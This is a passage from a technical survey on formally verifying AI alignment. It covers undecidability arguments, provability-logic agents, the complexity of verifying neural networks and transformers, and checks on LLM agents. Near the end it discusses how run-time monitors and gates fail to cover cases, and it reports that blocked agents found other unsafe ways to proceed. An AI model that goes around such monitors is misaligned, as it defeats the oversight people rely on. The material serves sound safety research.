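- A second AI system that supervises the first must be just as general, so the same problem arises for the supervisor.

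Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) argues that a checker can have any two of three properties, but not all three: soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one), and tractability (it runs in polynomial time). *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for all agents whether they count as artificial general intelligence, so no agent can contain a procedure that does.

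In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites such results as a reason to think alignment is not solvable, but grants that they concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. How much the argument establishes about a particular AI system depends on three of its steps.

### Behaviour, code and internal states

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. An algorithm can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, or whether the program halts on a given input within a million steps. Neither property is semantic, because two programs with the same outputs can differ in size and speed.

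Some decidable properties of code guarantee safe behaviour. Suppose a program has only one instruction that can make a payment, and that instruction always comes directly after a test for approval. The program then never pays without approval, whatever the rest of the code does. An engineer can check this structure without predicting the program's behaviour in general.

Requirements about knowledge are often not semantic either, because what an agent knows depends on its local state, and two programs with the same outputs may store different information. But a property that Rice's theorem does not cover can still be undecidable. Melo and colleagues list "ever reaches a certain internal state" as a semantic property, which strictly speaking it is not, but the proof still works if step 2 puts the program into that state.

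### Finite machines

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models cannot carry out every computation, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For these models, the argument rests on the NP-hardness of verifying neural networks, not on undecidability.

Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always halts. If its input has L bits, a program could in principle test all 2^L inputs. An agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever, but a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps makes its behaviour decidable again.

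Checking a system with finite memory is decidable but can still be impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 states as a limit for what one might check, whereas a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000. The complexity bounds of the earlier sections also apply, such as PSPACE-completeness for concurrent programs. This decidability depends on the whole system staying finite. Epistemic planning is undecidable even with a finite list of actions, because the models can keep growing.

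On a finite machine, a program can defeat its own verifier only if it has enough memory to run that verifier. A verifier for small machines can therefore be correct about all of them if it runs on a larger machine. Melo and colleagues add that verifying the larger machine would require a still larger one, so no verifier can cover all machines.

### All programs and this program

Agarwal's argument depends on an invalid inference from "no method works for all programs" to "there is no proof for this program". No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but Agarwal's own example of successful verification is a sorting algorithm with a proof that it always sorts correctly.

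Trakhtenbrot's theorem similarly rules out a general method for deciding whether a first-order sentence holds in all finite structures, but many individual sentences can still be proved to hold in all of them. For the weaker languages of knowledge, small-model bounds make it possible to decide whether any given formula holds in all models.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, but objects that the certificate does not carry over to the system's next version. A designer can, however, let the system adopt a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the safety requirement. If the first version meets the requirement and the proof system is sound, every later version meets it too.

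The theorem about self-modification does not apply to this design, because the theorem assumes a way of rewriting programs that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The checker also does not have to be as intelligent as the system it supervises, since it only has to go through a proof line by line. However, the system cannot adopt a change without a proof, even if the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code, which works in this way, among the methods that sacrifice something essential. The remaining disagreement is about how much a system loses by requiring proofs.

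Another argument of this family starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that every set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through. The proof uses a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". For large n, some statements of this kind are true but no checker can verify them. But these statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without determining this. The proof also uses an algorithm that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which is possible only if a program can identify them.

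### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

A checker can avoid false approvals by answering "safe" only when it has a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. Such a checker is sound but not complete, because any sound checker for arbitrary programs must fail to approve some safe ones. If every program that never makes an unapproved payment had a proof of this in some sound proof system, we could decide whether a program is safe by searching for a proof and a violation in parallel. One of the searches would always succeed, which would contradict Rice's theorem. But designers only need a proof for the program they want to use, and they can write it with a proof in mind.

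Agarwal also argues, without relying on Rice's theorem, that a fast checker cannot distinguish a good system from one that misbehaves on untested inputs, because it can test only finitely many. In the example, a classifier outputs 1 for numbers between 0 and 1 that lie above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input lies between 0.04 and 0.06, the tests cannot tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. The argument applies only to checkers that test the system from the outside, since a checker that reads the program can find θ and compare it with 0.05.

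Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components with proven properties. Their simplest example is a filter that tests each output of a network and replaces any that fails with a default known to pass. Every output of the combined system then passes the test, even if nobody understands the network, as long as the network always halts. The filter takes extra computing time and loses some useful outputs. The test also has to express what people want, which is a separate problem.

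How useful such a check is in practice depends on how often it answers "unknown". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for parts of systems built on large language models, with proofs in the formal language Lean. One certificate concerns how much edits to a text can change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The condition required for this certificate held for only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries, but for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs.

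Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In 2026 AI systems wrote many proofs that passed a computer check, including proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures. An engineer only has to trust the program that checks a proof, which is much simpler than the AI system that wrote it. Easier proofs should make "unknown" a less frequent answer, but Rice's theorem still applies. An AI system that searches for proofs is itself a program, so there are safe programs that it will never prove safe. It is also unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to agents, since a conjecture usually fits on a page and a formal description of an agent and its environment may not.

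### Agents that read each other's code

Designers can also restrict the agents themselves. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a class of agents for which an algorithm can always determine how any two will treat each other. Each agent reads the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects, once. Its payoff depends on both choices:

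| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other agent does, yet two agents that defect get 1 each when they could have had 2.

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so changing a comment in one copy's code ends the cooperation. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. PA is a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an agent that defects against it.

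When FairBot meets its own copy, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got the answer wrong at first.

### Provability logic and its finite models

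Löb's theorem explains this. Let □φ mean that PA proves φ. By the theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. By FairBot's definition, if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot does cooperate. PA can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that FairBot cooperates.

The logic of □ is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It adds the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ to K, the basic logic of relational models. Unlike knowledge in S5, provability in GL does not satisfy □φ → φ for every φ. PA cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, because by Löb's theorem it proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

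This is also why the checker for a self-modifying system should stay fixed. Suppose the system could also install a successor with a new checker that relies on PA. To prove in PA that the successor will adopt only safe versions, the system would have to prove that whatever PA proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving this in general. A human designer can instead assume that PA is sound and keep the checker fixed.

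GL has relational models too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the valid formulas of GL are exactly those true at every world of every finite tree in which the links are transitive and no world links to itself. Löb's axiom holds in these models because every chain of links ends. Suppose □φ is false at a world w. Then w links to a world v where φ is false but which links only to worlds where φ is true. So □φ is true at v, which makes □φ → φ false at v and □(□φ → φ) false at w.

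For formulas without variables, a single line of worlds is enough. Level 0 links to nothing, level 1 links to level 0, level 2 links to levels 1 and 0, and so on. □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. At level 0, □φ is therefore true for every φ, even a contradiction (⊥). This corresponds to the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA cannot rule this case out, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

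A formula without variables is provable if it is true at every level. As the level rises, its truth value eventually stops changing, and if PA is sound, this final value is its actual truth value.

### FairBot, level by level

Let f stand for "FairBot cooperates with its copy". By definition, f is true exactly where □f is.

- At level 0 there are no lower levels, so □f is true and f is true.
- At level 1, f is true at level 0, so □f is true and f is true.
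- At level 2, f is true at levels 0 and 1, so f is true again, and the same holds at every higher level.

Since f is true at every level, PA proves it. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Now let d stand for "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". DefectBot's cooperation is a contradiction, so d is true exactly where □⊥ is.

- At level 0, □⊥ is true, so d is true.
- At level 1, ⊥ is false at level 0, so □⊥ is false and d is false.
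- At every higher level, d is false for the same reason.

FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot. But PA cannot prove that it does, because of level 0.

Barasz and colleagues see it as a fault that FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which it could exploit, and they designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and if PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The additional axiom rules out level 0. Without it, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and would not cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself.

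The same method gives PrudentBot's choices:

| Level | FairBot against its copy | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against its copy | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Small changes to an agent's definition can reverse the outcome. Two copies of an agent that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects will always defect against each other, even though this agent seems more trusting than FairBot. At level 0 everything is provable, so both copies defect. At level 1 both have defected at every lower level, so they defect again, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level.

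Adding a true condition can also prevent cooperation. The simplest agent in a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot behaves like FairBot but also requires that PA be consistent. PA cannot prove that this agent cooperates, because such a proof would also establish PA's consistency. FairBot therefore never finds the proof it needs to cooperate, and both agents defect.

### The complexity of GL and of modal agents

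Deciding whether a formula is valid in GL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for K, T and S4. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that the problem for GL remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable, but can be solved in polynomial time for formulas without variables. Bou (2020), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, points out that the problem for K is PSPACE-complete even without variables.

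The line of worlds explains the difference. In a finite model of GL, whether a variable-free formula is true at a world depends only on the world's level, which is the length of the longest chain of links that starts there. If the boxes in the formula nest d deep, its truth value is the same at every level from d on, so a program has to check only levels 0 to d. This works even though GL, unlike S5, has infinitely many variable-free formulas that differ in meaning, as Kudinov and Rybakov observe.

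Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if a formula of GL describes its choice, with every reference to another agent's action inside a box. The formula may mention the opponent's action against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. PrudentBot's formula, for example, mentions the opponent's action against DefectBot. Calculating the agents' actions level by level always gives exactly one answer, because the truth of a boxed formula at each level depends only on lower levels. By contrast, if two agents copied each other's action directly, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would be consistent.

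The outcome of a match can be computed in polynomial time. As the level rises, a formula □ψ can change its value only once, from true to false. If m formulas of this form occur in a match and in the matches with simpler agents on which it depends, the table has at most m + 1 different rows. By contrast, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program cooperates with FairBot. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes such matches and used it to check their results.

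This calculation takes the agents' formulas as input, so someone must first establish that each program does what its formula describes. The class also rests on strong assumptions: each agent can read the code that the other will actually run, its search for proofs has no time limit, and both agents have the same fixed payoff table. Barasz and colleagues describe the reliable exchange of source code and the length of the computations as artificial. They add that in games with several good outcomes, agents like FairBot would still have to settle which one to aim for.

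### Limited proof search

Critch removed the assumption of unlimited search by using FairBot_k, which searches only for proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, two copies defect. To show that they cooperate for every sufficiently large k, Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose there is a proof that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, there is also a proof that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

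The result also covers agents with different code and different limits. Each agent must always cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must search for longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Even a finite search can be too long to complete. With 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, so an agent cannot try them all.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a similar agent, DupocBot(k) ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). Two of these agents form a program equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of game in Lean, and that an automated pipeline writes the proofs that particular pairs of programs cooperate.

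A program can also simulate its opponent by running its code, without proving anything about it. If two programs each simulate the other before acting, however, neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs that avoid this by sometimes acting without a simulation. One such program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With ε = 0.01, a match between two copies ends after 99 nested simulations on average, and both cooperate. DefectBot, which always defects, can exploit this program one time in a hundred.

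## Verifying neural networks and agents built on language models, since 2017

An agent such as FairBot follows a rule that can be written as a short formula. A neural network also computes a fixed function, but training sets its weights, often millions or billions of them. No formula states what the function is for, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

### Why each ReLU node doubles the cases

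A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU node is active if z is at least 0, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

Once we fix which nodes are active, the network is a linear function. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input in a given range produces an output in a given range. But each node may be active or inactive, so n nodes give up to 2^n cases.

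*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a tiny example network with one input x, two ReLU nodes and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Suppose we want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output above 1.

| Node with ReLU(x) | Node with ReLU(−x) | Inputs from 0 to 1 that fit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | all above 0 | x |
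| inactive | active | none | – |
| inactive | inactive | none | – |

No case gives an output above 1, so the answer is no. A third node would make eight cases, and 300 nodes make about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks with 300 ReLU nodes, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The 45 networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their tool starts without enforcing the rule that connects a ReLU node's input to its output, then corrects the nodes that break it. It splits a node into two cases only if repeated corrections fail, so it avoids checking most combinations of cases.

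Such a proof covers every input in the range, including inputs nobody has tested. But it covers only a single decision, and it starts from the numbers that reach the network, whether or not the sensors measured them correctly.

### The NP-completeness proof and its repair

In the worst case the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a propositional formula into a network. For example, the clause a ∨ ¬b ∨ c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)). If the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds the results for all clauses, and the sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

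But a network's inputs can be any real numbers, not just 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the sum inside each three-part clause is 1.5, so every clause counts as true and even a contradiction looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by choosing a small number ε and requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. This still allows x = 0.5, where the expression is 0. Requiring the expression to equal ε would allow only x = 0 and x = 1.

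In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and fixed gaps in both halves of the published proof. To prove membership in NP, Katz and colleagues had guessed an input and run the network on it, without showing that some suitable input can be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which nodes are active and solve the resulting linear program.

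Their proof also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit, because the number of cases is then limited too. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Checking a safety requirement is co-NP-complete, because it means showing that no bad input exists rather than finding one.

### Neural agents that act more than once

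Alessio Lomuscio's group, which also developed MCMAS, has studied control loops in which a ReLU network acts, the environment responds in one of several possible ways, and the network acts again based on what it observes.

| Agent's network | Requirement | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| no memory | CTL, limited number of steps | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| no memory | whether the system ever reaches a certain state | undecidable |
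| with memory | LTL, limited number of steps | decidable |
| with memory | LTL, no limit | undecidable in general |

coNEXPTIME contains the problems whose complements are in NEXPTIME. The results for agents without memory come from *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues. The results for agents with memory come from *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), and cover systems with several agents.

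Checking even an agent without memory can be undecidable, because the environment's state consists of real numbers, and a single real number can store a text of any length in its digits. Suppose the digits are all 1 or 3, as in 0.3113. A few ReLU nodes can tell whether the number is near 0.1 or near 0.3, and so read the first digit. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting that digit gives 0.113, which moves the next digit to the front. Such operations can simulate a Turing machine's tape, with one step of the machine for every few turns of the loop.

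If the number of steps is limited, a verifier can write the whole run as one set of constraints. In a network with 300 ReLU nodes, each node can be active or inactive at each decision, so ten decisions involve 3,000 such choices. The problem is decidable for any limit, but every further step can multiply the number of cases by 2^300. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) covers recurrent networks, which carry memory from each step to the next in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a variable with the value 0 or 1 can record whether a node is active.

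For requirements without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues use two methods that may not succeed. One searches for a run that returns to an earlier state. The system can repeat this loop forever, so such a run can refute a requirement like "the invoice eventually gets paid". The other looks for an invariant, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave. For example, suppose an agent spends half of its remaining budget x at every step, which a network can compute as ½ · ReLU(x). If the budget is at least 0 before a step, it is also at least 0 afterwards. Checking this one step proves that a budget that starts at 0 or more never becomes negative.

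Hosseini and colleagues speed up the search by calculating a range that contains every possible output of each node. The ranges can be too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, because at most one of them is above 0. But each can reach 1 on its own, so adding their ranges gives an upper limit of 2. A range with only safe values therefore proves safety, but one that includes unsafe values may be a false alarm, and the exact method is needed to check it. On standard benchmarks for reinforcement learning, the new procedures were faster than the earlier ones in every case, by up to a factor of ten.

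The requirements in these papers are purely temporal. In the 2025 paper, the basic statements in the requirements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the distance is at least 5". Hosseini and colleagues say that statements about hidden states would be easy to add.

Checking a requirement about knowledge, such as that the agent pay at step 10 only if it knows of the approval, would require a pair of runs, as in bounded model checking. If the agent knows the time, both runs have ten steps, and the agent must end both with the same observation and hidden state. The second run doubles the number of variables but adds only constraints of the same kind, so the check remains decidable.

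The answer might not mean much, though, because different histories rarely lead to exactly the same real numbers. The agent would therefore count as knowing almost everything it had observed, even if the network never used that information.

### Three kinds of attention

Language models are transformers, which represent a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. It gives every position a score and turns the scores into weights for an average. Practical models use the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, theorists sometimes replace it with simpler rules. For three positions with scores 2, 5 and 5, the weights are:

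| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| average hard attention | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| unique hard attention, leftmost | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unique hard attention copies information only from the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost, depending on the layer.

Theorists study verification by treating a transformer as a program that reads a text and then accepts or rejects it. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts no texts. For example, if a transformer accepts exactly those texts after which a payment agent would pay without approval, the agent is safe if the transformer accepts none. The equivalence problem is to decide whether two transformers accept the same texts, which an engineer might want to check for a model before and after an update.

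### Unique hard attention and very long texts

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve either problem, even if P = NP.

The lower bound again uses tiles, this time on a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows. A text lists the cells of the grid row by row. Each cell consists of its column number in N binary digits, a tile and a separator. Attention can then check the text as follows:

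1. At each separator, it looks back to the most recent separator. The transformer checks that the column number has gone up by one, or has returned to zero at the start of a new row, and that neighbouring tiles in the same row fit together.
2. It looks back to the most recent separator with the same column number. This belongs to the cell in the same column of the previous row, so the transformer can check that those two tiles fit as well.

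With N = 20, the grid has more than a million columns, but the transformer has to compare only 20 digits. The transformer accepts at least one text exactly when the grid has a correct tiling, and deciding whether it has one is EXPSPACE-complete.

For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially longer. Checking whether an LTL formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in its length, so the whole procedure takes memory exponential in the size of the transformer. The problem is easier, in NEXPTIME, if every layer attends only to earlier positions and selects the leftmost of those with the highest score. Such a layer finds the first matching position, but the tiling construction needs the most recent one.

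For each n, the same construction produces a transformer whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 tokens. Testing such a transformer on every text that anyone could store would not reveal that it accepts anything.

These results hold even at fixed precision, where every number in the transformer has a fixed number of bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) had already proved NEXPTIME-hardness at fixed precision, but for a more complicated kind of transformer.

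### Softmax attention can multiply

Emptiness is undecidable for transformers with softmax or average hard attention if precision may grow with the length of the text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proves this for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

Their transformers use attention only to take plain averages. If all scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight. One layer can then compute what fraction of the tokens are b's, and two layers can multiply fractions. For example, in a text of six tokens with two a's and three b's, the first layer gives every position the fraction of b's, 1/2. ReLU nodes then keep this number at each position with an a and replace it with 0 everywhere else. The second layer averages the results over all six positions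 and gets 1/6, the product of 2/6 and 3/6.

A transformer can therefore test whether the numbers of a's and b's satisfy a polynomial equation. For x² = 2y² + 1, a text with three a's and two b's passes, because 9 = 8 + 1. In general, some text passes exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is known as Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do it for every polynomial equation. The emptiness problem is therefore undecidable.

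### What changes when the length is limited

A deployed language model has fixed precision and a fixed context window, so it is a finite object. These results are consistent with that because each one drops the limit on precision, on context length, or on both.

| Precision | Length of the text | Attention | Checking that a transformer accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows with the length | unlimited | softmax or average hard | undecidable |
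| fixed | unlimited | unique hard | EXPSPACE-complete |
| finite | limited | two causal layers | co-NP-complete |

The proof for softmax needs precision to grow with the length of the text, because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values and cannot represent every fraction of a million tokens exactly. Sälzer and colleagues note that growing the number of bits with the logarithm of the length is enough. But no fixed number of bits is enough for all texts.

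The last row, from *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), concerns whether a transformer avoids a given output on every text that a finite automaton accepts, up to a length bound written in unary. If the transformer is unsafe, running it on a single offending text confirms this in polynomial time, so the problem is in co-NP. It is also co-NP-hard, even for transformers with one attention head per layer and no ReLU nodes. This puts it in the same complexity class as the problem for simple ReLU networks.

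Großmann cites the EXPSPACE result, among others, against alignment guarantees. The result shows that no efficient method works for all transformers and all text lengths, but for a model with a context limit, the relevant obstacle is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

An agent that can write to files or a database has memory outside its context window, so limiting the context does not make the whole agent finite. Computers also round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore state their result for a fixed order of calculation. A proof about a deployed model would also have to fix the order or cover every order the hardware may use.

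Tools for verifying ordinary feed-forward networks have improved over the past decade, and an annual competition compares them. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, such tools still largely cannot verify transformers. Researchers who want guarantees about language-model agents therefore mostly check something other than the model.

### Translating a plan into temporal logic

One option is to check an agent's proposed plan before the agent acts. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave language models planning problems from the benchmark PlanBench, each with a proposed plan in English. The models had to translate the starting situation, the actions and the plan into input for the model checker NuSMV, and the goal into an LTL formula. A variable for the current stage kept the actions in the right order. NuSMV then checked whether the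 plan reached the goal.

For comparison, Ramani and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether each plan was valid.

| Model and method | Unusable translations | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | – | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 alone | – | 99.6% |

The percentages in the last column leave out translations that NuSMV could not process. If these are counted as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV reached a correct verdict on about 89 per cent of the plans and GPT-4o with NuSMV on about 34 per cent. More than half of the plans were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been correct more often than using GPT-4o's translations.

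Both models did better without the model checker. NuSMV adds a proof, but it is about the translated plan and goal, so it guarantees something about the original plan only if the translation is right. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check even though they did not fully express what the plan meant. The method gives an engineer a precise description to inspect, and a counterexample if the check fails.

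A wrong translation can still lead to the right yes-or-no answer, so correct verdicts also overstate how good the translations are. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, collected in May 2026, on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Models newer than GPT-5 may well translate better, but somebody still has to establish that a particular translation is correct.

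### Treating the language model as an unpredictable choice

An engineer can model the program around a language model without describing the language model itself, by allowing it to choose any available action at every step. This method leaves the network's behaviour open, whereas Lomuscio's group describes the network exactly and leaves the environment's behaviour open.

In the payment system, suppose the language model can choose "pay", "wait" or "ask the supervisor". A few lines of ordinary code, the gate, carry out "pay" only if the approval message has arrived. Nobody can forge a message. The system then has four reachable situations:

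| Approved | Message arrived | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

The payment has gone out only in the last situation, where it has an approval. The requirement therefore holds whatever the language model outputs, even if the model is updated or an attacker controls its output. Without the gate, the model could output "pay" in the first situation, and the check would fail.

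A tool such as MCMAS can also check the version of the requirement that includes a knowledge condition. The gate satisfies this version for the same reason as in the first payment model, but this does not show what the language model knows.

The check does not depend on the size of the language model, because it does not involve the model's weights. The earlier complexity results for finite systems apply. The guarantee covers only what the surrounding code enforces, and it depends on the engineer describing that code and its environment accurately.

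Many useful requirements fail this check. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is false here because the language model might choose "wait" forever. The engineer can add the assumption that it chooses "pay" within ten steps of receiving the message. Tests can support this assumption, but the model checker does not verify it.

### Checking rules while the agent runs

A run-time monitor checks each action just before it happens. This takes little computing power because the monitor examines only the actual run, not every possible run. It can enforce "do not pay before the message arrives" by blocking any earlier payment, but it cannot enforce "eventually pay", because an agent that has not yet paid could still do so later.

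In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested such checks on negotiations between language-model agents. Their monitor compares each message with the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it, which they describe as much lighter than full model checking. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. In free-form conversation, the agents reached agreement in about 97 per cent of trials with one model and 93 per cent with the other. With a structured protocol, they reached agreement in every trial with both models. The improvement is only one or two trials per model, so it could easily be chance. The monitor also reduced the variation in outcomes for both models.

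A second experiment shows that a protocol's rules may determine little of what agents do. It used an auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. One model did this in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid its exact valuation in only one. Each agent's valuation is private, so a monitor that sees only the bids cannot detect when a bid differs from the valuation, and its rules cannot refer to the valuation.

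Agents may also get little useful work done when a monitor blocks their unsafe actions. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that used tools to carry out transactions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. In another study, of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in this literature their lowest rating for certainty, because each of the seven rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

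### How often specifications mention knowledge

No one seems to have published a count of how many specifications for language-model agents contain a knowledge operator, but the number is probably very small. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as a formula of LTL, CTL or PCTL (a version of CTL with probabilities), none of which has a knowledge operator. Ramani and colleagues use only LTL. They call their models Kripke structures, but the links represent actions, not what an agent considers possible.

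*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, applying dynamic epistemic logic to conversations. A language model, the interpreter, classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations. An observation such as "I see 401 errors" becomes a public announcement. An ordinary program then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and which still stand. Before an agent's next statement goes out, the program traces the claims it rests on and flags the statement if any of them has been withdrawn. In the payment system, the program would flag "pay invoice 12" once the supervisor had withdrawn the approval it rested on.

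The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no call to a language model. In a test with long lists of facts, 35 to 40 per cent of which were later replaced, accuracy on simple questions was 46 to 95 per cent without the method, depending on the model, and 94 to 98 per cent with it. The program received these updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from raw text instead, the method still did better than a system that retrieves relevant passages.

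Even here, the program that makes the final check reads only the dependency links and the status of each claim. It evaluates no formula of the form K_i φ, although the system stores a relational model of what the participants consider possible. The program guarantees that an approved statement depends only on claims that the map still lists as standing. If the interpreter misses the supervisor's withdrawal, the map still lists the approval, and the program lets the payment instruction pass.

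## What the formal models leave out

The gate in the payment system carries out "pay" only if the approval message has arrived, and a model checker can prove that no unapproved payment goes out. The proof covers four situations, which differ in three yes-or-no facts: approved, message arrived, paid. If the language model outputs "pay" twice, the gate carries out both, since the message is still there, and the supplier is paid twice. In the formal model, the second payment changes nothing because "paid" is already true. Formulas about these three facts cannot express a double payment, so they cannot rule one out. An engineer who thinks of this can add a counter, but the model checker cannot detect the problem because it searches only the situations in the formal model.

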